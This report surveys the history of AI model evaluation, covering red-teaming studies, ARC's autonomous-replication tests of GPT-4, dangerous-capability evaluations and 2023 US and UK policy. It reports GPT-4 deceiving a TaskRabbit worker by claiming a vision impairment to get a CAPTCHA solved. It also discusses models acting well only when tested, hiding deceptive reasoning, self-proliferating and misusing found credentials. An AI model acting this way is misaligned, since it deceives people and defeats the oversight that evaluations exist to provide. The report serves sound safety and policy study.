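Scaling laws let developers forecast a model's overall error but not its specific abilities. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that this combination is dangerous, because developers invest in a larger model knowing it will be better overall, then release it without knowing everything it can do. The researchers worked at Anthropic, which was building such models.

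The researchers compared the problem to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. A model's overall error is an average over many kinds of text, and any one task is a tiny part of it. They pointed to GPT-3's sudden success at addition and to Gopher, a language model from DeepMind. On a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25 percent, every version of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 percent, while the version with 280 billion scored 60 percent. In the researchers' experience, such jumps happened on a minority of tasks but were not especially rare.

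The jumps in ability may have been less sudden than they looked, because developers train only a few sizes of each model. OpenAI trained no version of GPT-3 between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so its ability to add numbers could have grown steadily across that gap. This makes little difference to officials, because the public gets the whole increase at once when a developer skips from one size to the next.

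Nobody can list in advance everything that a language model might do, either. To show this, the researchers asked models to predict whether people arrested in Florida would reoffend, a job they thought no language model should do. The largest model was right 63 percent of the time, close to the 66 percent of COMPAS, a commercial program for scoring this risk. When the prompt included race, the model wrongly flagged Black defendants who did not reoffend 2.2 times as often as white ones, compared with 1.9 times for COMPAS. A developer that hadn't thought to test the model on criminal records would not have found the ability or the bias.

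Ganguli and colleagues therefore wanted more red-teaming and better testing tools, including ones that search for new abilities instead of repeating a fixed set of questions. They also wanted governments to monitor what AI systems could do. Jack Clark, one of Ganguli's co-authors, had proposed such monitoring with Whittlestone the year before.

### Red-teaming at Anthropic and OpenAI

Later in 2022, Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). For the study, Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to talk to a chatbot and try to make it "behave badly". After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. Showing two replies doubled the chance of catching a bad one. Anthropic also used the workers' choices to train a second model to score harmlessness.

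The workers made 38,961 attempts on chatbots of three sizes, without knowing which of four types they were attacking:

- a plain language model with no special protection
- a model that Anthropic had prompted with examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation
- a model that generated 16 replies, of which the worker saw only the two with the best harmlessness scores
- a model that Anthropic had trained further to earn high scores, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback

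Anthropic's earlier tests, which used fixed questions, had suggested that prompting a model with good examples made it safer. But when the chatbots were attacked, the prompted ones did not do significantly better than the plain ones. The chatbots that chose from 16 replies were the hardest to break, though often because they avoided answering. Only the chatbots with further training became harder to break as they got larger.

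The trial showed that a fixed test can overstate a model's safety, but the trial was a poor way to test for expert knowledge. Anthropic did not know what the workers were experts in, and let them decide what counted as harmful. About 50 of them made 80 percent of the attempts. Someone without training in chemistry can usually recognise an insult but cannot tell whether instructions for making a poison would work.

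In August 2022, the month it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI began recruiting specialists to test the model. More than 50 eventually took part, from fields including cybersecurity, nuclear risk, fairness and law. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), experts on weapons put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 sometimes saved them several hours without making the answers less accurate. But many of its answers were too vague to use, and longer ones were more likely to contain mistakes. Cybersecurity experts found that GPT-4 could explain some software flaws but was poor at exploiting them.

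The comparison with search engines was useful because a model adds little danger if it only repeats what anyone can find as quickly elsewhere. But the comparison covered only the questions the experts chose. OpenAI acknowledged that most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its way of finding them probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies were already thinking about.

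### The Alignment Research Center's tests

OpenAI also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, led its evaluation team, ARC Evals. The team later became METR, and Barnes was its head of research when Filan (2024) interviewed her for *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*.

ARC wanted to know whether a model could keep itself running and spread without human help. The model would have to earn money, rent servers and copy itself onto them. Barnes explained in the June 2023 interview *Crash Testing GPT-4* that most technologies do limited damage because a person has to decide when to use them. An AI system that sought power and could operate without a person would not have that limit.

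Her team treated this ability, *autonomous replication*, as the minimum threshold for concern. The team assumed that nobody would try to stop the model, so a model could cross the threshold and still be easy to shut down in practice, but they preferred to err on the side of caution.

A language model only produces text, so ARC connected GPT-4 to a program that could carry out its instructions:

1. The program sent GPT-4 a goal and a list of available actions, such as running code.
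2. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning and chose an action.
3. The program carried out the action and sent back the result.
4. GPT-4 chose the next action, and so on, until it finished the task or got stuck.

A person watched GPT-4 and could step in. GPT-4 could give parts of a task to copies of itself. The tasks included making plans, setting up software on a new server, tricking a chosen person by email, hiding evidence of its activity and hiring people online for small jobs.

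When GPT-4 failed, the team considered whether it would have succeeded with slightly better tools, then tried to provide them. GPT-4 had no good way to use the web, so a person acted as its browser and made the clicks it specified. The team expected other people to build a tool for this soon, and by the time of the interview, OpenAI's plug-ins had already given GPT-4 access to the web. Sometimes a person picked the best of several options GPT-4 produced, or corrected a fact it had made up. Some of this help, such as the corrections, stood in for *fine-tuning* (further training on examples of the task), which the team could not do with GPT-4 at the time.

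The best-known test involved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with the puzzle. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted GPT-4 to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

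In this example, GPT-4 produced a useful lie while pursuing a task, but a person was doing its browsing, so the example doesn't show that it could have done the whole job alone. OpenAI also warned that it had hand-picked the examples in its report.

Overall, ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at autonomous replication. In one task, GPT-4 wrote a detailed plan for an email scam but did the steps in the wrong order, sending victims a link before it had built the website. Barnes thought it approached the subject more like someone advising potential victims than like a scammer. It had extensive knowledge but had trouble applying it to the situation.

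ARC tested only early versions of GPT-4, without fine-tuning them. The version OpenAI released in March 2023 could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test that version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the risk.

ARC also tested Anthropic's chatbot Claude before its wider release. By June 2023, Barnes's team had not found ways to make the models much better at the team's test tasks. *ARC Evals new report*, which announced the team's first public report on these tests, called the work a pilot study.

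### Extreme risks, and the difference between ability and behaviour

In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues) proposed making such tests a routine part of AI development. The 21 researchers who wrote it included Whittlestone, Clark, Paul Christiano of ARC, and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* counted a risk as extreme if an AI system might contribute to tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage, or severe political and social disruption, such as a war between states. It left out harm from a model that does an important job badly, because existing tests of accuracy and reliability already covered it. It also excluded risks that depend mainly on how AI interacts with society as a whole, which testing a model reveals less about.

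A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something harmful, while an *alignment evaluation* tests whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities to test for.

| Capability | What the model might be able to do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems without detection |
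| Deception | Make up believable lies and remember what to hide |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs, or get them to do things they otherwise would not |
| Political strategy | Plan how to gain influence in a complicated political situation |
| Weapons acquisition | Get hold of weapons or help someone build them |
| Long-horizon planning | Carry out plans with many steps and adapt when something goes wrong |
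| AI development | Build dangerous AI systems, or speed up the work of people who do |
| Situational awareness | Tell whether it is in training, in a test or in real use |
| Self-proliferation | Escape from its computer, earn money and run copies of itself |

Customers also pay for some of these abilities. A company that sells an AI assistant wants it to plan well, so it would be reluctant to remove that ability. The greatest danger would come from several abilities combined, and a user could supply whatever the model lacked. For example, a model that could not earn money might still be dangerous if a wealthy criminal funded it.

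Shevlane and colleagues advised developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming the worst about how someone would use it or how it would behave. To release such a model, developers would need very strong protection against misuse and very strong evidence that it behaves as intended.

That evidence is harder to get than evidence of an ability. A single success shows that a model can break into a computer, but to show that it would never do so without permission, a tester would have to know how it behaves in every situation, including those she has not thought of. Asking the model is not enough, because it might say it does not mind being shut down and still resist when it has a real chance to.

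### A hypothetical model, from training to release

Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model called Heron with ten times the compute of its previous model. To measure the risk of cyberattacks, its staff set up a closed practice network and write 20 tasks that involve breaking into it. The numbers are invented.

| Version | Tasks completed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Previous model | 2 |
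| Forecast for the finished Heron | 5 |
| Heron, halfway through training | 8 |
| Finished Heron, as the company tests it | 9 |
| Finished Heron, after an outside auditor fine-tunes it | 14 |

The company makes its forecast by testing its previous model and several small experimental ones. It then tests Heron regularly during training and pauses halfway through because the score is already above the forecast. Its researchers find a large collection of hacking tutorials in the training text. They remove the rest of the collection and decide to train a smaller model than they had planned. They could have trained Heron to fail the 20 tasks instead, but Shevlane and colleagues warned against changes that improve only the test results. Heron might have kept the underlying skill and used it on a task outside the test.

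The results also affect *security*. A thief who copied Heron's weights could use it without the company's restrictions. The company therefore isolates the computers that run Heron, limits its internet access and requires two people to approve any change to the system. It also hires experts to try to break in. Before its engineers start using Heron to write code, the company checks whether Heron might insert hidden flaws.

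Next, the company has to decide about *deployment*. Heron refused some of the tasks in the company's own tests, but it completed 14 after the outside auditor fine-tuned it to stop refusing. The auditor now tests the version that the company wants to release. She sends it 1,000 disguised requests for help with a cyberattack, and it helps with 30. She also leaves a password where Heron can find it, though its task does not require it. Heron uses the password twice in 500 trials.

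The company decides that this is not good enough for a public release. It gives Heron to 50 customers whose identities it has checked, does not let Heron run code, and monitors how they use it. It plans to admit more customers gradually if all goes well. Two months later, a customer connects Heron to a new security tool. The company repeats the tests with the tool, finds that the score has risen to 17, and blocks the connection.

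For *transparency*, the company shares its risk assessment with outside experts for criticism before the release. It tells the regulator and other developers about the problem in training, and publishes research on why Heron used the password. It also gives ministers a demonstration. It withholds the exact scores from competitors because they might rush their own models to catch up.

Shevlane and colleagues did not set limits for these decisions. They wrote that "sufficiently concerning" results should delay or stop training, but did not say whether 8 out of 20 would qualify. A company under commercial pressure could release Heron to everyone despite these scores. The researchers wanted policymakers to require outside audits of highly capable models and to make clear that developers should not deploy models that pose extreme risks. Until governments did so, the company would make every decision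 in this example itself.

### Abilities that testers miss

A test that finds nothing does not prove that a model is safe. Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in every 1,000 attempts. Testers who make 300 attempts have a 74 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74). They would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing the problem at least once. If users made a million attempts, they would get dangerous help about 1,000 times.

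Users may also discover better ways to use a model than its testers knew. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that large models often do much better when they write out their reasoning step by step, so an evaluator who tested GPT-3 at its release would have underestimated its abilities.

Barnes wanted to deal with this by adding a margin of safety. Evaluators would correct a model's mistakes by hand, or fine-tune it, and ask whether it would then be dangerous. In future, an auditor might get a fixed budget for improving a model and judge the improved version. Developers would also have to predict how much their models would improve with better tools, and have the models tested more often if those predictions were too low. These measures make evaluators less likely to miss an ability, but nobody knows how large the margin should be.

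The margin also depends on how much freedom the testers get. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, METR and Britain's institute both tested it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, described METR's work as an initial exploration of the model's ability to act autonomously. The post also raised the suspicion that the British testers had only shallow access, and warned that users with more time and newer methods might find dangerous abilities that such testers had missed. The suspicion was based on what Anthropic had not said, so it is weak evidence about the access, but the warning applies to any short test.

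Since then, the models have also become too capable for some of the tests. METR measures a model by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4's time horizon at about three and a half minutes. In May 2026, it put that of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. An evaluator can conclude from these results that the model is far more capable than GPT-4, but cannot determine the limit of its abilities.

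Tests of self-proliferation have a similar problem. RepliBench, a later set of 86 tasks, covers skills such as obtaining compute and avoiding detection. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks such tests, listed a score of 68 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its *RepliBench* page. By April 2026, that page had not been updated for 13 months, so an official who relied on it would have had no scores for newer models. The score also does not show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could combine these skills to survive on its own, because a single failure could stop it.

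A developer whose model fails the easy tasks can argue that the model cannot cause extreme harm. Once a model succeeds at the hardest tasks available, the developer has to argue instead that the model behaves well or that the safeguards around it work. METR has begun examining such arguments. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks in 2026 attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. The exercise could not show that no others remained.

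### Models that behave differently in tests

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that reduced their emissions during official tests. An AI model that could recognise a test might also behave better than usual during it, even if no engineer intended this. It might have learned in training that good behaviour earns rewards when people are watching.

Barnes thought evaluators could rule this out for some models by showing that the models could not reason well enough about their situation. That argument works only for weak models, not for the capable ones that evaluators most need to check.

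She also suggested testing the developers' safety methods. A research team would train a model to write deceptive plans in a hidden set of thoughts and friendly remarks in a visible set. A developer would then try to make the model honest while seeing only the visible thoughts. If the hidden thoughts were still deceptive afterwards, nobody should trust the developer's method. To avoid creating a dangerous model, the team could train the model to hide rude comments instead of deceptive plans. Success with rude comments would be encouraging, but the method might still fail on a model that had learned to deceive on its own.

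Shevlane and colleagues wanted testers to try a wide range of situations, including tempting ones like the password in the Heron example. They also hoped that researchers would learn to read a model's goals from its internal workings, so that they would not have to rely on its behaviour. Researchers could not yet do this in 2023, and Shevlane and colleagues listed a model behaving well in order to pass its tests among the problems that evaluation might not solve.

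### Access, and what evaluators can publish

OpenAI decided whether ARC could test GPT-4, which versions it could use, and what it could do with them. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can choose not to invite it back. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but the possibility gives evaluators a reason to soften their criticism.

Shevlane and colleagues accepted that outside auditing was underdeveloped. They wanted developers to test their own models, because employees know how a model works and can examine it more closely than an outsider using an API. Outside researchers and auditors would then check the developers' work. Brundage and colleagues had proposed third-party audits in 2020, and by 2023 several employees of leading developers were willing to ask governments to require them.

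Voluntary access has since become deeper in at least one case. METR lists reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, published in October 2025 and March 2026, and a policy from February 2026 on protecting confidential information. By comparison, ARC had not been able to fine-tune GPT-4. But METR could do this work because Anthropic agreed to it, so the reviews are not evidence about companies that refuse.

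Shevlane and colleagues also warned that publishing a report on a new dangerous ability could encourage others to develop it. Criminals could use the evaluators' prompts or train a model on their test questions. Published questions could also end up in other models' training data, which would make the tests less reliable, so the researchers suggested keeping some tests secret.

The evaluators' supporters disagreed about how much information to share. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a 2023 post written at the request of Barnes's team, argued for sharing more, though its writer acknowledged that this was controversial. The team's first public report, published shortly afterwards, included no transcripts of the tests and no details of the programs the team had connected to the models. Government officials could look up HELM's prompts and answers, but an official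 who doubted ARC's conclusion about GPT-4 would have had to ask ARC or OpenAI for the records, or get access to the model and repeat the tests.

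## US federal steps toward model evaluation in spring 2023

OpenAI published ARC's results on GPT-4 in March 2023. The next month, the US Commerce Department asked the public how outsiders could check companies' claims about their AI systems. By the end of June, Anthropic had asked Congress to fund a government testbed, the White House had announced a public test of leading chatbots, and OpenAI's chief executive had told senators that the most powerful models should require a licence.

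### The Commerce Department's consultation

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, launched the consultation on 11 April (NTIA, 2023). The notice published in the Federal Register (2023) two days later listed 34 questions and set a 12 June deadline for responses. NTIA had no power to regulate AI companies and promised only to write a report.

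The agency asked how companies could give outsiders reliable evidence that an AI system is legal, effective and safe. It noted that people used the main terms inconsistently. An *assessment* often means an organisation's own review of its system, while an *audit* often means an outside review against an accepted benchmark. An auditor may work without the company's help, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, or with substantial access to its models and processes.

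Among other things, NTIA asked:

- whether audits can have much effect without legal standards and enforceable limits on risk
- whether trade secrets and confidentiality agreements get in the way of audits
- what audits cost, and who should pay
- whether riskier systems should come with a quality certificate
- how accountability should work when a company builds its product on someone else's general-purpose model

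Advocates of auditing had raised several of these problems before, and NTIA's notice cites their work, including Raji and colleagues' study of outside audits and the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues.

NTIA also listed rules that already applied to particular uses of AI. Since 2011, the Federal Reserve had advised banks to have "objective, informed parties" look for the limits of their models. Colorado required insurers to test their algorithms for unfair discrimination and show the state their results. New York City had passed a law requiring bias audits of some hiring software. These rules, like most of the EU's draft AI Act, covered known uses rather than general-purpose models such as GPT-4.

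*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), NTIA's final report, says the agency received more than 1,440 comments. About 1,250 came from individuals and about 175 from organisations or people representing them. Of the comments from organisations, about 48 percent came from companies and trade associations, 37 percent from advocacy groups, and 15 percent from universities and other research organisations. The commenters chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample of Americans, and their comments were more useful as a source of ideas. Several commenters borrowed from computer security. Anthropic and Microsoft discussed red-teaming, and Google DeepMind suggested paying people who find faults.

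The final report came out on 27 March 2024, according to NTIA's *Fact Sheet* (2024). It makes eight recommendations to the federal government.

| Type | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Guidance | Write guidelines for audits and auditors; improve standard disclosures by developers; clarify who is liable for harm |
| Support | Pay for testing tools, data, computing and staff; fund research on testing |
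| Requirements | Require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk models and systems where needed; build capacity to handle risks that cut across industries; require good practice from contractors and grant recipients |

Goodman's most far-reaching proposal was compulsory evaluation, which for some models would begin before release and continue afterwards. She acknowledged that some agencies would need new legal powers to require it. She also expected auditors to need separate criteria for different risks, such as dangerous capabilities in a foundation model and discrimination in hiring. Advocates of frontier testing and advocates of algorithmic audits could therefore both find support in the report.

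Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the emphasis on regulation. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), she argued that US policy should encourage businesses to hire AI developers and engineers, not "more auditors and lawyers", and that voluntary frameworks adapt faster than regulation. Voluntary frameworks can change quickly, but they also let a company skip a test it expects to fail.

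The report appeared almost a year after the consultation opened, too late to influence the October 2023 executive order in which the president gave NIST new testing tasks. Officials could, however, have read the comments before the order was issued.

### Anthropic's proposal to enlarge NIST

On 20 April 2023, nine days after NTIA launched its consultation, Anthropic published *An AI Policy Tool for Today*. While others were calling for new regulators or a pause in AI development, Anthropic suggested a simpler first step, giving NIST more money to measure AI. Jack Clark told VentureBeat that this "doesn't require anything too wild" (*As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost*).

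The accompanying memo, Anthropic's *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), asked the congressional subcommittees responsible for NIST's budget to increase funding for its AI programmes by $15 million and staffing by 22 posts from fiscal year 2023 levels. NIST had already requested $5 million and about 11 posts of this, so Anthropic was proposing another $10 million and 11 posts. AI Business' *Google-backed Anthropic Calls for More Public Funding for AI Standards* reported that just under $40 million of the $1.6 billion requested for NIST would go to AI. If both figures cover the same programmes, Anthropic's proposal would bring the total to almost $50 million.

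Anthropic examined NIST's past budgets, which are a better guide to its actual resources than the spending limits in the U.S. Code. The 2020 budget was the last to give NIST all the AI staff it had requested, adding 12 posts at the start of 2021. Staffing levelled off a year later. Anthropic expected 22 more posts to double NIST's AI staff, which implies that the agency had about 22. The budget figures are approximate because NIST sometimes combined AI with other programmes.

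The new staff would catalogue existing tests, check whether they were scientifically sound and design better ones. They would also write standards for finding vulnerabilities and for disclosing information about complex systems. Anthropic's most ambitious suggestion was a testbed for language models, similar to NIST's face recognition test. Developers could voluntarily use it to find risks before releasing a model and to compare the model with the best available.

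If each of the 22 posts had cost $200,000 a year, together they would have used $4.4 million of the $15 million. The remaining $10.6 million would have paid for a great deal of testing, since computing for HELM cost less than $100,000. Access would probably have been a bigger problem than computing, because the memo does not explain how NIST would keep its questions secret or why a developer that expected a poor result would take part.

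Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 paper clearly influenced this proposal. The memo cites it to support the claim that government's ability to assess AI had fallen behind, and Clark promoted the memo in the press.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest. It listed "a market for system certification" among the benefits, and a company that presents itself as unusually careful could use a certificate to attract customers. Taxpayers would have paid for tests that Anthropic needed anyway, and a voluntary testbed would not have restricted what it could sell. But the money would have gone to a public agency that could also have exposed faults in Anthropic's models. Anthropic also supported independent audits and regulation, and did not present measurement as a substitute for them. Its commercial interest is a good reason not to let companies choose the tests, though it only weakly supports leaving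 NIST short of staff.

NIST later requested $47.7 million for its AI work in fiscal year 2025, close to the total that Anthropic's figures imply. *Policy Recommendations*, by the advocacy group ARI, urged the Congress that took office in January 2025 to provide the full amount. NIST had taken on new work in the meantime, including the US AI Safety Institute, so the similar totals do not show that Anthropic persuaded it.

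### The public test at DEF CON

The White House also arranged some testing that did not depend on the budget. On 4 May, its *Fact Sheet* (2023) announced that Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI would take part in a public evaluation of their AI systems in August at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The evaluation would use software built by Scale AI. CSET's *Summer of AI Action* notes that Vice President Kamala Harris also met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI that day.

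The outside groups AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised the contest. The White House science office helped design the challenges, according to the White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023). Cohere and Meta joined the developers, and contestants tested models from eight companies.

Each contestant had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, and winners received a graphics card. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, included a task to make a model falsely claim a qualification, such as being a licensed therapist. Other tasks involved political misinformation, bias against particular groups and security breaches.

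Over two and a half days, 2,244 people took part, including 220 students whom SeedAI had flown in from 18 states, according to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The participants and models exchanged about 165,000 messages, or 74 per person. If half of these were the models' replies, the average contestant sent about 37 messages, fewer than two for each task. The organisers therefore collected a large number of attempts, most of them short.

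The organisers published their findings in April 2024, about eight months after the contest. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reported that the chatbots were rather hard to trick and that the findings did not establish how common such failures are. CyberScoop wrote that the contest had exposed "wide gaps" in the models' safety systems.

Both descriptions can be true. Suppose a trick works once in every 100 attempts. A contestant who sends 37 messages has a 69 percent chance of failing every time (0.99^37 ≈ 0.69), and may well conclude that the model is safe. But 2,244 contestants sending 37 messages each would succeed about 830 times in total.

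A mass test is good at showing that a failure is possible. It can also bring in people a company would not think to hire. A community college student might try a dialect, a local rumour or a stereotype that none of OpenAI's expert testers for GPT-4 knew about.

The contest could not measure how often ordinary users encounter these failures, because the contestants were trying to cause them. It was also a poor test for the most dangerous abilities. Like Anthropic's crowdworkers, contestants without the right training could not judge instructions for making a weapon, and 50 minutes is too short to test whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack. The organisers tested only text models, and researchers at Humane Intelligence accepted that public red-teaming cannot replace other measures, according to *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024). The White House had promised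 a test of existing systems, so the exercise did not establish a routine for examining models before release.

The following year's contest was more systematic. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) explains that participants documented flaws in a single model instead of looking for one-off tricks that worked on several. They used Inspect, free testing software from Britain's AI Safety Institute.

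### The Senate hearing of 16 May

Twelve days after the White House announcement, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) lists the witnesses as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor.

Altman proposed that Congress create an agency to license AI, adopt a set of safety standards, and require independent audits, as the law firm Crowell summarises in *Overview of the First U.S. Senate Hearing on the Oversight of A.I*. The licences would apply to the most powerful systems, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023).

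Hygo News' *Samuel Altman CEO OpenAI ChatGPT on AI Regulations Senate Hearing* reproduces part of the exchange, in which Altman said the standards would include dangerous-capability tests that a model must pass before deployment. His example was a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape, which he said OpenAI had already used. He was probably referring to ARC's work on GPT-4. If so, a small non-profit's experimental test became part of a proposal for federal law in two months. Altman also wanted outside experts, not only the company or the agency, to check whether models met the standards.

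Marcus suggested a safety review like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the FDA's rules for medical devices, as Goodman describes them, most low-risk devices need no review before sale, most medium-risk ones require the maker to notify the agency, and most high-risk ones need its approval. Congress could have similarly required approval for only the most dangerous AI models.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, Democratic senators Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and Republican senator Lindsey Graham supported a federal AI agency.

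Montgomery wanted rules for specific uses of AI and opposed regulating the technology itself, according to the Associated Press' *ChatGPT chief says artificial intelligence should be regulated* (2023). Under her approach, a bank would have to follow rules when it used a model to decide on loans, but the model's developer would not need a licence to release it. This would leave harmless uses unregulated but, like audits of particular uses, could miss risks in the model itself.

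A more practical objection to licensing was that the tests were not ready. An agency that refuses a licence has to show which test the model failed and why the pass mark is reasonable. In January, NIST had acknowledged that experts disagreed on how to measure AI risks, and ARC's tests were still a pilot study. An agency that began issuing licences in 2023 might have blocked harmless models or, worse, officially approved dangerous ones.

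A licence for models, like one for large training runs, could favour established companies such as OpenAI. Goodman later warned that even requiring companies to notify the government before release could slow or discourage development, though it would give officials a chance to ask for a test.

### The advisory committee and NIST's working group

On 23 May, the White House released its first update since 2019 to the plan that guides federal spending on AI research (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2023). A month later, the government published advice from the National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress had created in the same law that gave NIST its AI mandate. Montgomery was a member of the committee, which MeriTalk describes as a group of 26 experts.

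The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) dated its first report May 2023, but the report was announced on 22 June, according to Nextgov's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* (2023). The report contains 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions, by the count in NAIAC (2024). The committee called for more funding for AI work across the government, which would include NIST's. It also proposed an "AI research and innovation observatory" to measure AI progress (NAIAC, 2023).

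An observatory could have given the committee regular data on progress towards artificial general intelligence, one of the subjects Congress had told it to follow. Whittlestone and Clark had proposed much the same monitoring in 2021, though the similarity alone doesn't show that the committee got the idea from them. The committee could only advise, so it could not set up the observatory itself.

Also in June, NIST formed a public working group on generative AI. Experts from companies, universities and other organisations volunteered to help NIST apply its risk management framework to systems that produce text and images, and to support its work on testing them. NIST had few AI specialists of its own, so the volunteers could be useful in writing guidance. But they had other jobs, and some worked for the companies whose models NIST might want to test.

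NIST gained some outside expertise through the working group. The consultation, the Senate hearing and the advisory committee produced only opinions and proposals that spring, and Anthropic's testbed depended on money that Congress had not approved. The DEF CON exercise created testing capacity, but outside groups ran it and it lasted less than three days. At the end of June, federal scientists still had to ask developers for access if they wanted to test unreleased models.

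## British proposals between March and July 2023

On 29 March 2023, the British government published a plan to regulate how people use AI rather than the technology itself. By the end of June it had a taskforce with £100 million to spend, and three leading developers had promised to give it access to their models. That summer, researchers, two former politicians and a co-founder of Anthropic offered the government four plans for finding out what AI could do.

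### The white paper's central functions

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) lists five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. AI should be safe and secure, suitably transparent, and fair. Someone should be accountable for it, and people should be able to contest its decisions. For example, the equality and data protection regulators could issue joint guidance to help recruitment companies check their shortlisting software for bias. The government did not plan to create an AI regulator. The principles would have no legal force at first, but the government expected to require regulators to take account of them later.

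The government argued that the risk from a foundation model depends on its use. A chatbot that summarises a long article poses very different risks from the same chatbot giving medical advice. But some risks would fall between regulators, so the government planned to do several jobs centrally. Three of them involved gathering information:

- *monitoring and evaluation*, to check whether the new framework worked and whether it held back innovation
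- *risk assessment*, to keep a register of AI risks across the whole economy
- *horizon scanning*, to follow new trends in AI with the help of companies and researchers

The monitoring function would therefore have measured the regulation more than the AI. The risk function was closer to the concerns of frontier testers, because it was to cover unlikely but very serious dangers, including biosecurity risks and threats to humanity's existence. Its staff would have gathered knowledge from companies, regulators and academics, so an official who wanted to know whether a new model could help with a cyberattack would still have depended on other people's findings.

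Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed the plan's risk function in comments included in a response from CSER, the Cambridge centre where Whittlestone had worked. He was also pleased that the government was considering whether to monitor the compute used for training and require reports on the largest models.

Others thought the plan was too weak. Ritchie and colleagues quote Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the House of Lords committee on AI, predicting "toothless exhortation" by regulators and no regulation where no regulator existed. The journal article *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* says the sector-by-sector approach led to some useful initiatives, but that a growing emphasis on weakening checks would undermine it, particularly for general-purpose systems.

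The plan was also slow. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that the first versions of all the central functions were not due until more than a year after the white paper. The UK government was still promising consultations on the risk register and the monitoring framework in February 2024, when it published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation government response*.

### The taskforce's first purpose

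The government announced £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April. According to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the taskforce would follow the model of Britain's COVID-19 vaccine taskforce and report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Its main aims were to build "sovereign" capability so that British public services could benefit from foundation models, and to encourage businesses to use them.

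The only spending the announcement specifies is on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, though it does not divide the money between capability and safety. The first public-service pilots were to start within six months. The announcement mentions safety repeatedly, mostly as a way to win the trust that businesses and the public would need before adopting AI. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, went further, saying that the taskforce would give priority to safety and reliability, but the announcement contains no plan to examine companies' models before release.

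The emphasis changed within two months. In May, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and discussed the danger AI could pose to humanity's existence. At the end of the month, all three signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In June, Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety. The order of events that Ritchie and colleagues describe makes it plausible that the companies' warnings influenced the government, but does not prove it.

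On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. He had signed an open letter in March calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government said that safety research before the summit would be "a key focus" and that AI companies had agreed to give the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models. Hogarth agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe.

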